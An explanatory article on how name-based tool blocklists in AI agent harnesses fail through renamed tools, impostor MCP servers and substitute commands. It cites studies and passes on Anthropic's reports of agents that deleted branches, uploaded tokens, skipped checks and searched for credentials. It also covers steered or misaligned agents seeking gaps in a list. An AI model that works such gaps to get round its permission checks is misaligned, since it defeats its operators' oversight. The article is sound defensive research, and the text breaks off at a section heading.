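# How name-based tool blocklists fail when gating autonomous AI agents

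## How an agent's tool calls are checked against lists of names

A name-based tool blocklist, or denylist, is a list of patterns that the software around an AI agent checks when the agent requests an action. If the action's name matches a pattern, the software refuses the request. The patterns are tool names or the opening words of commands. Products usually pair the blocklist with an allowlist of actions that may run without approval, and they send some or all of the remaining actions to a person for a decision. Network firewalls have filtered traffic in much the same way for decades.

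### From text to action

A language model produces only text. It can act only because a developer has connected it to tools, which are functions such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. A separate program, the harness, receives the request, decides whether to allow it, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then writes another call or a final answer. In its glossary for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness performs the permission checks, so instructions in a prompt can change what Claude attempts but not what Claude Code allows, as Anthropic notes in its documentation on permissions.

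Some tools ship with the harness. Others come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources. A provider runs a server that offers tools. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back a definition of each tool, containing a name, a description, an input schema and, optionally, a display title. To use a tool, the harness sends a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments. The announcement of the July 2026 version of the standard includes a sample call to a tool named `search`, with one argument, the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool runs in the provider's code, so the harness can judge the call only by the name, the arguments and the provider's own description.

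The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names be unique only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. Harnesses that connect to several servers commonly add a prefix. Claude Code, for example, uses `mcp__puppeteer__puppeteer_navigate` for the `puppeteer_navigate` tool from a server named `puppeteer`. In the July 2026 version of the specification, the tool's name is also copied into an HTTP header, so a gateway between agent and server can authorize a call without opening the request body. The arguments appear only in the body unless the server's developer marks them for copying too, so the gateway may have little except the tool's name on which to base its decision.

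### One call through the gate

Suppose a programmer lets Claude Code record changes in the version-control program git but does not want it to publish them. The settings file could contain this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands. The part in parentheses is the specifier, which narrows the rule to some uses of the tool. The model finishes its edits and requests `Bash` with the command `git push origin main`. The harness refuses because the command matches the deny pattern. If the model had requested `git commit -m "Fix date parser"`, the command would have matched only the allow pattern, and the harness would have run it without asking the programmer.

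In Claude Code's patterns, a star stands for any text, including spaces, and everything before it must appear as written. Small differences in spelling change what a rule covers: `Bash(ls*)` matches both `ls` and the unrelated program `lsof`, but `Bash(ls *)` doesn't match `lsof` because it requires a space after `ls`. Docker Agent uses similar wildcards but ignores case, according to Docker's manual page *Permissions*. Zed's *Tool Permissions* says that the code editor's built-in agent uses regular expressions, a richer pattern language in which `\brm\b` matches the command "rm" but not the word "storm". Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, writes the rule from the example as `shell(git push)`, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*.

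Rules in Claude Code must use the exact tool names listed in Anthropic's *Tools reference*, which can differ from the labels a user sees on screen. For example, the transcript labels one tool "Stop Task", but its real name is `TaskStop`, so a rule written with the label matches nothing. Claude Code warns about this at startup for deny and ask rules.

A call can match entries in more than one list, so every product checks its lists in a fixed order. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Zed uses the same order, while Docker Agent checks its allow rules before its ask rules. All four products, including Copilot CLI, give the blocklist priority over the allowlist. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of command blocklists, simplifies the common design to the same three lists, except that its third list is mostly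 implicit and contains whatever the other two leave out.

A setting determines what happens to those remaining calls, and it can matter more than any single rule. The table shows the behaviour that Anthropic, Docker, GitHub and Zed document.

| Product and mode | A call that no rule matches |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Mostly waits for a person; file reads in the project and read-only commands run |
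| Claude Code, auto | Mostly goes to a second model for review; read-only actions and edits in the working directory run |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | Gets a refusal wherever Manual mode would ask |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Runs, with a few exceptions |
| Docker Agent, strict | Waits for a person, even if it only reads |
| Docker Agent, balanced | Runs if the software labels it safe; otherwise waits for a person |
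| Docker Agent, restricted | Runs if the software labels it safe; otherwise gets a refusal |
| Docker Agent, autonomous | Runs |
| Copilot CLI | Runs if it only reads; otherwise waits for a person |
| Zed, as shipped | Waits for a person |

A default-deny gate refuses any call that no rule matches, while a default-permit gate lets it run. Claude Code's dontAsk mode and Docker's restricted mode are close to default-deny. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode and Docker's autonomous mode are default-permit, so the blocklist is almost the only thing that can stop a call in those modes. Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default, where a second model reviews calls that the rules leave undecided.

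### The gate as a function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness built around this kind of gate and write the decision down as a function. Lightly restated, it is

$$D(t, a, \sigma, P) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{deny}\}$$

where *t* is the tool, *a* the arguments, *σ* the state of the running system (the current mode, for instance) and *P* the policy, meaning the rules in force. *Sema Code* (2026), which presents another coding harness, defines a gate with the same three outcomes over an operation and the context of the session.

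Each rule in Agentao has four parts: a test on the tool's name, a test on the arguments, a test on the state, and an outcome. The rule matches a call only if all three tests succeed:

$$\text{match} = q_n(n) \wedge q_a(a) \wedge q_s(\sigma)$$

A pure name rule is the special case in which the second and third tests succeed for every input, leaving only $q_n(n)$, a test on the name. If a policy contains only such rules, two calls to `send_message` get the same verdict whether the message goes to a colleague or to a stranger, and whether or not the agent has just opened a file of passwords. Two tools with different names can get opposite verdicts even if they do the same thing. The rule also uses only part of the first input. Jin and colleagues record a tool's name and the function it resolves to as separate fields of a call, and the rule tests only the name.

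The check does not use the effect of a call, meaning the change it makes or the information it reveals. That effect depends on the tool's code, the arguments and the state of the machine, and is determined only when the call runs. Rules with specifiers account for some of these factors. Docker's `write_file:path=/etc/*` matches the path a file would be written to, and Agentao's read-only mode refuses any tool whose definition does not mark it as read-only, but both rely on a description of the call rather than its result.

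Agentao's harness calls the function inside a loop. It first assembles the context and queries the model. If the reply contains no tool calls, it is the final answer. Otherwise the harness puts the calls into a standard form, returns an error for malformed ones, and computes a verdict for each of the rest. It runs the allowed calls, and it runs those in the ask category if the host application confirms them. For each denied call, it adds a notice of the denial to the model's context. Then it queries the model again. A denied call therefore does not end the task, because the model still has its goal and its context now shows that one route to that goal is closed.

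Agentao's fallback procedure, which Jin and colleagues describe as conservative, refuses malformed calls, unknown tools and a set of actions it treats as always unsafe. But it lets a known tool run if no rule matches it and its definition has no flag requiring confirmation. Such tools are permitted by default, so protection depends on whether someone set the flag.

### Why a shell command behaves like a tool name

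A shell tool is hard to control by name because it takes a line of text and runs whatever programs are named in it. A single entry in the list of tools therefore stands for every program on the machine. GitHub says a shell command "can do anything your user account can do". A rule on the tool's name alone would have to permit all of that or none of it, so people write rules on the command text instead. These rules nearly always match the program's name, sometimes with a subcommand, as in `sudo`, `rm` or `git push`.

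In the formula, a rule on shell commands tests an argument, but in practice it is a name rule one level down, because the shell looks up a program by its name and runs it, just as the harness does with a tool. *Sema Code* splits a command line into sub-commands, compares the head of each with a list of permitted names, and asks the user about any that aren't on the list. Claude Code also splits compound commands. A deny rule applies if any part matches, while an allow rule has to cover every part that needs permission. Before matching, Claude Code removes certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, that only launch another program, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`.

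All this parsing helps find the right name, but it does not establish what the program will do. Chen and Lin define a blocklist rule as a test on a command and its arguments, so the result depends on how the command is written, not on what the command does to the machine. Anthropic similarly says that a shell deny rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

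### Removing a tool and refusing some of its uses

In Claude Code, deny rules that look alike in a settings file can work differently. A bare name such as `Bash` removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it. A scoped rule such as `Bash(rm *)` keeps the tool in context but blocks matching calls when the model makes them. Wildcards can also remove tools, so denying `mcp__*` removes every server's MCP tools.

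GitHub's Copilot CLI has a separate option for each mechanism. The `--excluded-tools` option hides tools from the model, and `--deny-tool` refuses permission to use them. GitHub's stated reason for hiding tools is that a model may waste a turn trying a forbidden tool it can see. Jin and colleagues likewise distinguish registration (which tools the model can see and call) from authorization (whether a given call may run), and they treat authorization as the layer that enforces the policy.

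Removing a tool is less precise than writing a scoped rule, but it restricts that tool more effectively, because no wording of a command can get through a shell tool that is not there. Removal also blocks every harmless use of the tool. Harmless uses make up most of what a coding agent does with its shell, which is presumably why people write scoped rules at all. When a scoped rule blocks a call, the model gets a refusal message and can still use the tool. Neither kind of rule restricts the agent's other tools.

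### An agent that errs and an agent that someone steers

How much a gap in the list matters depends on why the agent makes a dangerous call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log in which one agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all of them to overeagerness, meaning the model was trying to help and went further than the user intended. It counts honest mistakes separately, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, but the agent acts in good faith in both cases.

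An agent acting in good faith may still try to get around an obstacle. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, the agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Both agents were trying to finish their tasks, and nobody had told them to get around anything.

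The other case is an agent that someone steers. An attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, the model reads them, and its next calls serve the attacker. This is prompt injection. Jin and colleagues accordingly treat the model as an unreliable component that others may manipulate, though not as malicious in itself. Chen and Lin assume more. Their adversary can dictate the commands the agent proposes and knows the list in full, which is realistic because projects often store these lists in the same repository as their code. (Anthropic also names a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. For the gate, that seems closer to the steered agent than to the erring one, since a model of this kind may also look for the gaps.)

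A blocklist that covers the usual form of a dangerous command will stop many honest mistakes, because an agent acting in good faith mostly writes commands that way. Someone who has read the list needs only one uncovered form to get around it. Vendors make the same distinction in what they promise. Docker, for example, writes that its permissions help prevent accidental operations but that nobody should rely on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents.

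A list of tool names can fail in three ways. The first is renaming, in which a provider or harness gives the same tool a different name and the rule may no longer match it. The second is substitution, in which the rule matches as its author intended, but the agent achieves the same effect through a tool or program the list permits. The third is chaining. Each rule applies to one call at a time, so several calls that are acceptable individually may together produce the result the author meant to forbid.

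## Why a tool's name does not establish what the tool is

Renaming a tool, which mostly defeats deny rules, is the simplest of these failures because it requires no ingenuity from the agent. A rule can also fail when a tool changes but keeps its name, because the rule still matches the name even though its author never examined the changed tool. This mostly affects allow rules.

### Who chooses the name

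The provider names its own tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that names have at most 128 characters and use only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, but the protocol does not test whether a tool called `get_weather` fetches the weather. Before MCP had a standard name format, implementers used different separators, according to Model Context Protocol's *Specify format for tool names*, which proposed one. The provider also writes the annotations, which are optional hints about how a tool behaves. Harnesses must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

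When a harness adds a prefix to tell its servers apart, the obvious source for that prefix is the name each server gives itself, which the server normally attaches to every result. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on that name for security decisions because the protocol doesn't verify it. Two unrelated servers may also report the same name.

Claude Code identifies a server by the label the user gave it in the configuration. LimaCharlie, a security platform that runs agents on Anthropic's software, does the same, according to its *Tool Permissions & Profiles*. A tool's full name is `mcp__` + *s* + `__` + *t*, where *s* is the user's label for the server and *t* is the provider's label for the tool. A rule on the full name covers whatever the configuration entry *s* currently offers under the label *t*.

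A rule in a Claude Code settings file can match an MCP tool only by its name. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code skips `mcp__` rules with parentheses when it loads the file, although a deny rule given on the command line can test an argument.

### One tool under several names

In the MCP specification's example, the tool `get_weather` has the display title "Weather Information Provider". If someone copies that title from the screen into a rule, the rule matches no tool, as with Claude Code's "Stop Task" label.

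Harnesses also alter tool names. Claude Code replaces dots and spaces in a server's label with underscores, so rules for a server configured as `my.server` have to begin with `mcp__my_server__`. If a user also had a server labelled `my server`, both would get the same prefix, and a wildcard rule on that prefix would match both servers' tools.

A tool's name also depends on how its server was installed. When a plugin called `my-plugin` provides a server called `database-tools`, the names of the server's tools begin with `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_database-tools__`. Tools from connectors that Claude Code fetches from claude.ai begin with `mcp__claude_ai_`. An organization that denies `mcp__database-tools__*` therefore blocks the server for people who configured it by hand, but not for those who got it through the plugin.

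Docker's policies for MCP servers have a similar gap. Whoever registers a server chooses its name, and the same server can be registered under several names. Rules on later calls match the registered name, so they must include every name used for that server, according to Docker's *MCP access policies*.

Different products use different names for the same kind of tool. The shell tool is `Bash` in Claude Code and `shell` in the rules of Copilot CLI. Google's *Policy engine* includes an example in which it is `run_shell_command` in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A team that moves its rules from one product to another has to translate every name, because a rule with an untranslated name blocks nothing. Names can differ even between closely related products. LimaCharlie lists the tool that starts a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the task) as `Task`, while Anthropic's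 page on permissions calls it `Agent`. A rule with one name works in a harness that uses the other only if the harness treats the two as aliases.

Anthropic has built some such aliases. In Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app, Claude runs shell commands through a tool called `mcp__workspace__bash`. A deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool also blocks the Cowork tool, but an allow rule for `Bash` never approves it. For PowerShell, the Windows command shell, Claude Code translates common aliases before matching, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem` also covers `gci` and `dir`. This works when the vendor knows that two names refer to the same thing, but it can hardly know that for every server a third party publishes.

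Updates can also rename tools, for reasons that may have nothing to do with security. *Tool Naming Convention* (January 2026), from the payments company Block, records an example in the company's Trailblaze project. When the developers began to enforce a naming convention, they renamed the three existing tools that broke it: `adbShell`, `androidSystemUiDemoMode` and `clearAppData`. The last sounds like a tool that a cautious user might have blocked.

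Adobe's *Tool Naming Conventions* advises tool authors to rename a tool only when necessary and to consider keeping the old name as a deprecated alias. An alias keeps old allow rules working, but old deny rules block only the alias, so the tool is still available under its new name.

Providers revise their tools often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on the release histories of MCP servers, compared servers' initial tools with their latest versions and found that providers had deprecated 22.1% of the initial tools and modified another 32.5%. Some of the deprecated tools presumably came back under another name, but the figures don't separate those from tools that disappeared.

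### `reports` and `reports__v2`

When two labels are joined with a separator that can also occur inside a label, the full name may not show where the first label ends. Suppose a user has two servers, `reports` and `reports__v2`, and the second offers a tool called `export`. Its full name is `mcp__reports__v2__export`. A tool called `v2__export` on the first server would have exactly the same full name.

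Claude Code settles the doubt differently depending on which list the rule stands in:

| Rule | In the allow list | In the deny or ask list |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__reports` | Covers the tools of `reports` only | Covers the tools of both servers |
| `mcp__reports__v2` | Covers no tool of `reports__v2` | Covers every tool of `reports__v2` |
| `mcp__reports__v2__*` | Covers every tool of `reports__v2` | Covers every tool of `reports__v2` |

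The second row is explained by how Claude Code interprets the rule in each list. In the allow list, `mcp__reports__v2` refers to a server named `reports`, and presumably to a tool there called `v2`. In the deny list, it can also refer to a server named `reports__v2`.

This errs on the side of refusing, which seems right, because a wrongly refused call wastes some time while a wrongly approved one may do much more harm. But it also makes what a rule blocks depend on which other servers the user has installed. If a user denied `mcp__reports` a year ago and now adds `reports__v2` to replace it, the old rule blocks the new server too. And a user who tests a short rule in the allow list will misjudge what the same rule covers in the deny list. To block `reports` alone, the user has to write a rule for each of its tools or rename one of the servers.

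Gemini CLI has had a cruder version of the problem. It joins the labels with single underscores, and its code treated the first underscore after the prefix as the boundary. It therefore parsed the server name `my_server` as `my`, and the tool name `my_tool` on that server as `server_my_tool`. The contributor bisma-nawaz, who proposed a fix, points out that underscores are common in server names and that the error affected policy matching. The fix compares the full name with the list of known servers and takes the longest match. This should resolve most cases, but a name would still be ambiguous if a harness had servers called `my` and `my_server`, and `my` offered a tool whose name began with `server_`.

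### Rules that lapse without notice

At startup, Claude Code warns about deny and ask rules that match no known tool, but the check skips any name that contains an underscore. The full name of every MCP tool begins with `mcp__`, so the check skips every deny or ask rule for an MCP tool. Claude Code warns a user who types `TaskStpo` for `TaskStop`, but it gives no warning when the user misspells a server in an `mcp__` rule, or when the rule was correct and the provider has since renamed the tool.

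The exemption probably exists because the available MCP tools depend on which servers are connected, so an unmatched name at startup is weak evidence of a mistake. But the exemption also removes the warning from the tools whose names Anthropic doesn't control.

When an allow rule stops matching its tool, someone usually notices, because the calls it used to approve start prompting a person again. A deny rule that stops matching gives no such sign. Suppose a sales team's settings allow `mcp__crm__*`, which covers every tool of its customer database, and deny `mcp__crm__delete_contact`. If an update renames the tool to `remove_contact`, the deny rule matches nothing and the wildcard covers the new name, so the agent can delete contacts without asking anyone, even in Manual mode.

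MCP servers that support tool-list change notifications should send one to subscribed harnesses when their list of tools changes, and the harnesses can then fetch the list again. The notification doesn't include which new name replaces which old one, only that the list has changed, so a harness has no basis for applying the old name's rule to the new name.

### One name for several tools

In all of these cases the tool stayed the same, but it is at least as common for a tool to change while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP ecosystem, examined servers with more than one version in the registry, the public catalogue where providers list them. Of these, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host, with no mechanism for informing people who had already installed them.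 These figures don't include changes in what individual tools do, because the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions.

An update can also widen a tool's powers while keeping every old call valid. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found at least 76 such changes in 228 pairs of releases, drawn from the official reference servers and 15 heavily downloaded third-party ones. One mobile automation server, for example, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. An old allow rule on any of those 37 names would now approve the expanded tool. Two packages account for most of the changes, and the pilot does not estimate how common they are among MCP servers in general.

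The party behind a tool's name can sometimes change. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in the summer of 2025. Four of the registries hold only links, nearly all of them to GitHub. Some links led to accounts that their owners had deleted or renamed, and GitHub eventually lets other people take the old names. Li and Gao counted 212 listed servers that a stranger could take over because the owner had deleted the account, and 304 because the owner had renamed it. A user who installed one of these servers after a takeover would see the same name in the registry as before.

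A harness that gives each tool a distinct full name must also use that name when it runs the call. Li and Gao tested four harnesses with tools of the same name on two servers. One, the code editor Cursor, prefixed each tool's name with the server's name in the list it gave the model, but ignored the prefix when it made the call. Whichever tool the model picked, Cursor ran the one listed first, and the list followed the order of the configuration file. Cursor may have changed since those tests. In a harness with this fault, a gate that checked the model's request could approve one tool while the harness ran another.

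### Whether a copied name misleads a model

Before any rule applies, the model chooses a tool based on labels that providers write. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) measures how easily a second provider can attract a call meant for the first, a result it calls misbinding. The test environment had a legitimate server with one tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, and an impostor server with another. The impostor controlled only its own tool's listing and code.

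The experiment varied three things about the impostor's tool. Its name was either identical or unrelated to the legitimate tool's. Its description was unrelated, copied, or a version of the original with added claims of official approval. Its interface either accepted the arguments the task needed or did not. This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. Ten differently worded requests, repeated five times each, gave 50 trials per condition for each of five models. In every trial the model chose the legitimate tool, chose the impostor's, or asked the user for clarification.

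The table gives five of the twelve conditions. Each cell shows the percentage of trials in which the model chose the impostor, followed by the percentage in which it asked.

| Impostor's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same name, copied description | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
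| Same name, compatible interface | 12 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 60 / 22 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Same name, copied description, compatible interface | 100 / 0 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval, compatible interface | 4 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

An impostor tool that shared only its name with the intended one misled a model in one of 250 trials. When the impostor also had a copied description and a compatible interface, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the wrong provider every time. Claude Sonnet 5 asked instead of choosing in 47 of 50 trials and chose wrongly in the other three. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but this evidently made no difference to the three models that always chose the impostor.

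The interface seems to matter most. When the impostor had the same name and a copied description, making its interface compatible raised the average rate of wrong choices from zero to 78%. A matching name alone did little harm, but when the impostor offered ten tools with identical or nearly identical names, GPT-5.4 chose one in 28% of trials, even though nothing else about them fitted the task. The other four models still never did, although Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked much more often.

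These results come from one task in one test environment, and Anbiaee and colleagues expect other tools and models to give different rates. More importantly, the experiment measures which tool the model chooses, not how often a permission rule matches the wrong tool.

If a harness checks only a tool's bare name, it treats two tools with the same name alike, so an allow rule meant for the real one also approves calls to an impostor. Matching the full name works better because it includes the server. A rule that allows `mcp__vault__data_fetch_and_store` doesn't match a tool of the same name on another server, so a misdirected call gets the default handling, which may include review by a person. That person still has to notice the different prefix in a request that otherwise looks as expected.

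The last row of the table shows that four models sometimes chose a tool whose name had nothing to do with the task. Nobody could have added that name to a blocklist without already knowing that the server existed.

### Binding a rule to a provider and a definition

The remedy that Anbiaee and colleagues draw from this is to bind the tool that runs to the provider authorized to offer it. A rule can go one step further and fix the definition as well. For an allow rule, the test on the name *n* then becomes

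$$\text{match} = (n = n_0) \wedge (p = p_0) \wedge (h(d) = h_0)$$

where *p* is the provider's verified identity, *d* is the tool's full definition and *h* is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the definition changes. The values marked 0 are those that the user approved.

Adding the same conditions to a deny rule would weaken it, because each one narrows what the rule matches. A provider could then exempt a tool by editing one word of its description. It makes more sense to block tools by refusing or holding back any that fail the check, whatever their names.

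*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool is unchanged since its approval. It lists remedies including signed definitions, stored hashes and pinned versions. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, had already proposed such a scheme, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The provider puts the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs it with a private key. The harness checks the signature against the provider's public key before showing the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is invalid, the harness can hide the tool or refuse to run it.

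A tool with a valid signature still needs the user's approval. The first time the tool appears, the harness asks for that approval and stores the tool's version number and a hash of its definition. When the tool appears again, the harness compares its version and hash with the stored ones. If both are unchanged, the earlier approval stands. If the version is the same but the hash differs, the harness records possible tampering and asks again. A newer version also needs a new approval, and for an older version the harness follows its operator's policy.

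Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that a user approves for fetching pictures. Some weeks later, the tool begins to search the user's documents under the same name and version number. Under ETDI, a changed definition would trigger a new approval request. A renamed tool would too, if its identifier changed with its name, because the harness would have no stored approval for it. In the sales team's case, the harness would have asked for approval before running `remove_contact`, but the person answering would still have had to remember why the old name was on the blocklist.

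Parts of this are in use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system that verifies a server's clearance before admitting it, then permits only the tools listed for that server. The system could not yet clear individual tools or revoke a clearance. Docker's rules for registering a server can check its resolved identity along with its chosen name. They can also check other attributes listed in Docker's *MCP policy reference*, such as the command that launches a local server. Rules applied after registration rely on the name again.

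Adoption is difficult because providers have to sign their definitions, harnesses have to check them, and somebody has to keep the keys safe. The number of approvals is also a problem. The releases that *SchemaCaps* compared introduced 907 new tools, and every policy it considered would have asked the user about each one, not counting changes to existing tools. People who get that many requests may well stop reading them.

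Pinning a tool's version also does not guarantee that its behavior stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) tested the identity of MCP tools by sending them fixed requests and comparing the answers over time. Between two rounds of tests, four servers had to be reinstalled at the exact versions on record. Three of their tools then behaved differently, including two whose behavior had changed completely on the scale used. One possible cause is that pinning a package's version does not always pin the versions of its dependencies.

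The gap is wider with a remote server, because the code runs on the provider's machines and the user's harness sees only a description of it. ETDI lets the definition include a hash of the server's interface specification, so changing that specification requires a new version and a new approval. But a provider can keep the same interface and do something else with the data it receives. Signing code that the user runs locally doesn't establish what that code does either. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) considers releases in which the signature covers the manifest, the code and the dependencies. Such a signature establishes who published the files, but any hidden routine in them carries the same valid signature as the rest of the code.

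A call can be unsafe even when the tool's identity is correct. Suppose an email tool comes from the right provider and has not changed since the user approved it. If a steered agent gives it a confidential file and a stranger's address, the tool's name, signature and hash all still match, and the tool sends the file. Anbiaee and colleagues therefore present provider binding as an addition to authorization, sandboxing and user consent, which govern what a tool may do once the agent has chosen it.

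## How blocking one name leaves the same action available under another

A rule that blocks the intended tool can still fail to prevent the action, because an agent often has several ways to do the same thing. In Claude Code, for example, a user can restrict the WebFetch tool to a few approved domains, but Anthropic warns that this does not prevent network access if the agent is also allowed to run shell commands, since programs in the shell can reach any address.

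The set-up guide in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) contains a Claude Code settings file that, according to the guide, blocks all web access. The file denies five names, which are Claude Code's two web tools and three download programs, and it allows every other shell command. Many other programs can open a network connection, and the rules let them run. (The file also turns on a sandbox, so the study did not rely on those five rules alone.)

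Many tools can produce the same effect, so a blocklist is easy to leave incomplete. Completing it means giving up tools that people need for ordinary work, because a single tool can produce many effects, most of them harmless.

### What it takes to block an effect

Chen and Lin define the problem for shell commands, but their definitions fit any set of tools. With each rule *r* as a test on a command *c* and its arguments *a*, a blocklist *L* blocks a call if at least one of its rules matches:

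$$L \text{ blocks } (c,a) \iff \exists\, r \in L : r(c,a) = \text{true}$$

An operation, their term for an effect, is a function *o* from one state of the system to another. A call performs *o* if running it turns the state *s* into *o*(*s*). Now let *P*(*o*) be the set of all calls on a given machine that perform *o*, and let *B*(*L*) be the set of all calls that the list blocks. Their definitions then give three cases:

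| Case | Condition |
|---|---|
| The list ignores *o* | $P(o) \cap B(L) = \emptyset$ |
| The list fully blocks *o* | $P(o) \neq \emptyset$ and $P(o) \subseteq B(L)$ |
| The list incompletely blocks *o* | It blocks some calls in $P(o)$ but not all |

(The printed formula for full blocking contains a stray negation. The version here follows the prose around it.)

The list counts as targeting an operation *o* if it blocks at least one call that performs *o*, but *o* remains available if another call that performs it is not blocked. The two calls may belong to programs with quite different purposes and internal workings, as long as they produce the same state. The second call does not have to exploit a flaw in any program, since it may be an ordinary, documented use.

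Suppose an agent has five tools, *T*₁ to *T*₅, and each of them can delete a customer record. A blocklist that names only *T*₁ and *T*₂ blocks deletion incompletely. Adding *T*₃ and *T*₄ would block four of the five tools, but an agent steered by an attacker could still delete the record through *T*₅ until the list named that tool too.

By contrast, an agent acting in good faith habitually uses some tools more than others. If it would use *T*₁ for 70% of deletions and *T*₂ for 20%, blocking both stops 90% of its first attempts. What happens next depends on whether the agent accepts the refusal or looks for another way to finish its task.

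Suppose also that the team uses *T*₄ every day to correct addresses. Blocking *T*₄ by name would prevent deletions through it but also stop this work, so the blocklist's author may well leave it off the list on purpose. A rule that checks its arguments could in principle allow corrections and block deletions, if the arguments show which is which.

### Testing 1,709 lists from GitHub

Chen and Lin applied these definitions to blocklists that people had published with their code. They found 24,453 repositories with lists for Claude Code and sampled 1,000 of them. They added 136 lists for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 573 for OpenCode, an open-source agent. The 1,709 lists contained 13,332 rules, about eight per list. Most of the lists came from small projects, and only 80 belonged to repositories with 100 or more stars (GitHub's public bookmarks).

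The study covered seven effects on a file: reading its contents, writing to it, creating it, deleting it, copying it, changing its mode (who may read, write or run it) and changing its owner or group. It left out moving a file because that amounts to a copy and a deletion. It also left out running code because that leaves no single trace in the file system, but it counted changes the code made to files.

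Chen and Lin built a pipeline called ShellSieve to find the commands that produce each effect. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the documentation for the commands named in the lists and for the programs on a standard Debian Linux installation. The model proposed arguments with which each command might produce one of the seven effects. ShellSieve then ran every proposal in a sandbox and checked the result. To test whether a command read a file, it put a random token in a test file and looked for the token in the output. To test for a change of mode, it compared the file's permissions before and after. ShellSieve sent failed proposals back to the model with the error message, for up to five revisions.

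The last step compared the two sets of results. If a list blocked one command that deletes files, ShellSieve looked for other commands that delete the same files but match no rule in the list. The whole evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use. Whoever writes a list could afford to check it this way, and so could an attacker who had read it.

Across seven effects, each with its own set of lists, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted an effect missed at least one command for it. Rashidi (2026) misreads this range as depending on the class of bypass in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers.

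The problem appeared in popular projects as well as obscure ones. When Chen and Lin grouped the lists by their repositories' star counts, the rate was above 44% for every effect in every group. Repositories with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven effects, but there were only 11 of them, so the difference may mean little. The rate was also above 46% for each of the three agents.

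### Why the lists miss so many commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. They did not ask any authors, so each test uses a measurable stand-in for what an author knew or wanted.

One explanation is that authors do not know all the commands. As a measure of how well known a command is, Chen and Lin used its rank in the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of which packages people install and use. For six of the effects, less popular commands were more likely to get past at least one list. For deletion, popularity made almost no difference. (The paper's summary of this test claims the pattern for all seven effects, which contradicts its own description of the deletion curve.)

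Another explanation is that blocklist authors know a command but leave it off because it has other uses. The 35 commands that could produce more than one of the seven effects got past a median of 664 lists, while the 109 commands with a single effect got past a median of 281. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the effect size (Cliff's delta of 0.30) is small on the scale Chen and Lin use.

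They take this as support for deliberate omission, but the numbers would probably look similar if nobody had omitted anything on purpose. A command that can both copy and delete files can get past lists that target copying and lists that target deletion, so it has more chances to be counted. The result does show that multi-purpose commands account for more of the gaps, but interviews would be needed to learn whether the people who wrote the lists left those commands off on purpose.

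Chen and Lin found that blocklists missed commands more often when the commands' TLDR pages stated the blocked effect. These pages are short community-written summaries of a command's most common uses. Of the commands whose pages state an effect, 40.1% got past a list that targeted it, compared with 5.7% of the others. For reading files, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. Chen and Lin therefore reject the explanation that commands are missed mainly because they hide what they can do.

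This comparison is weaker than it looks. Most commands whose pages don't mention reading files presumably can't read them in the required way, which lowers the 15.3% figure regardless of what authors know. If that group is much larger, 15.3% of it could also be more commands than 45.0% of the other group. The figures do show that many of the missed commands are plainly documented. This is consistent with the popularity result, since a little-known command can still have clear documentation.

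### The cost of completing a list

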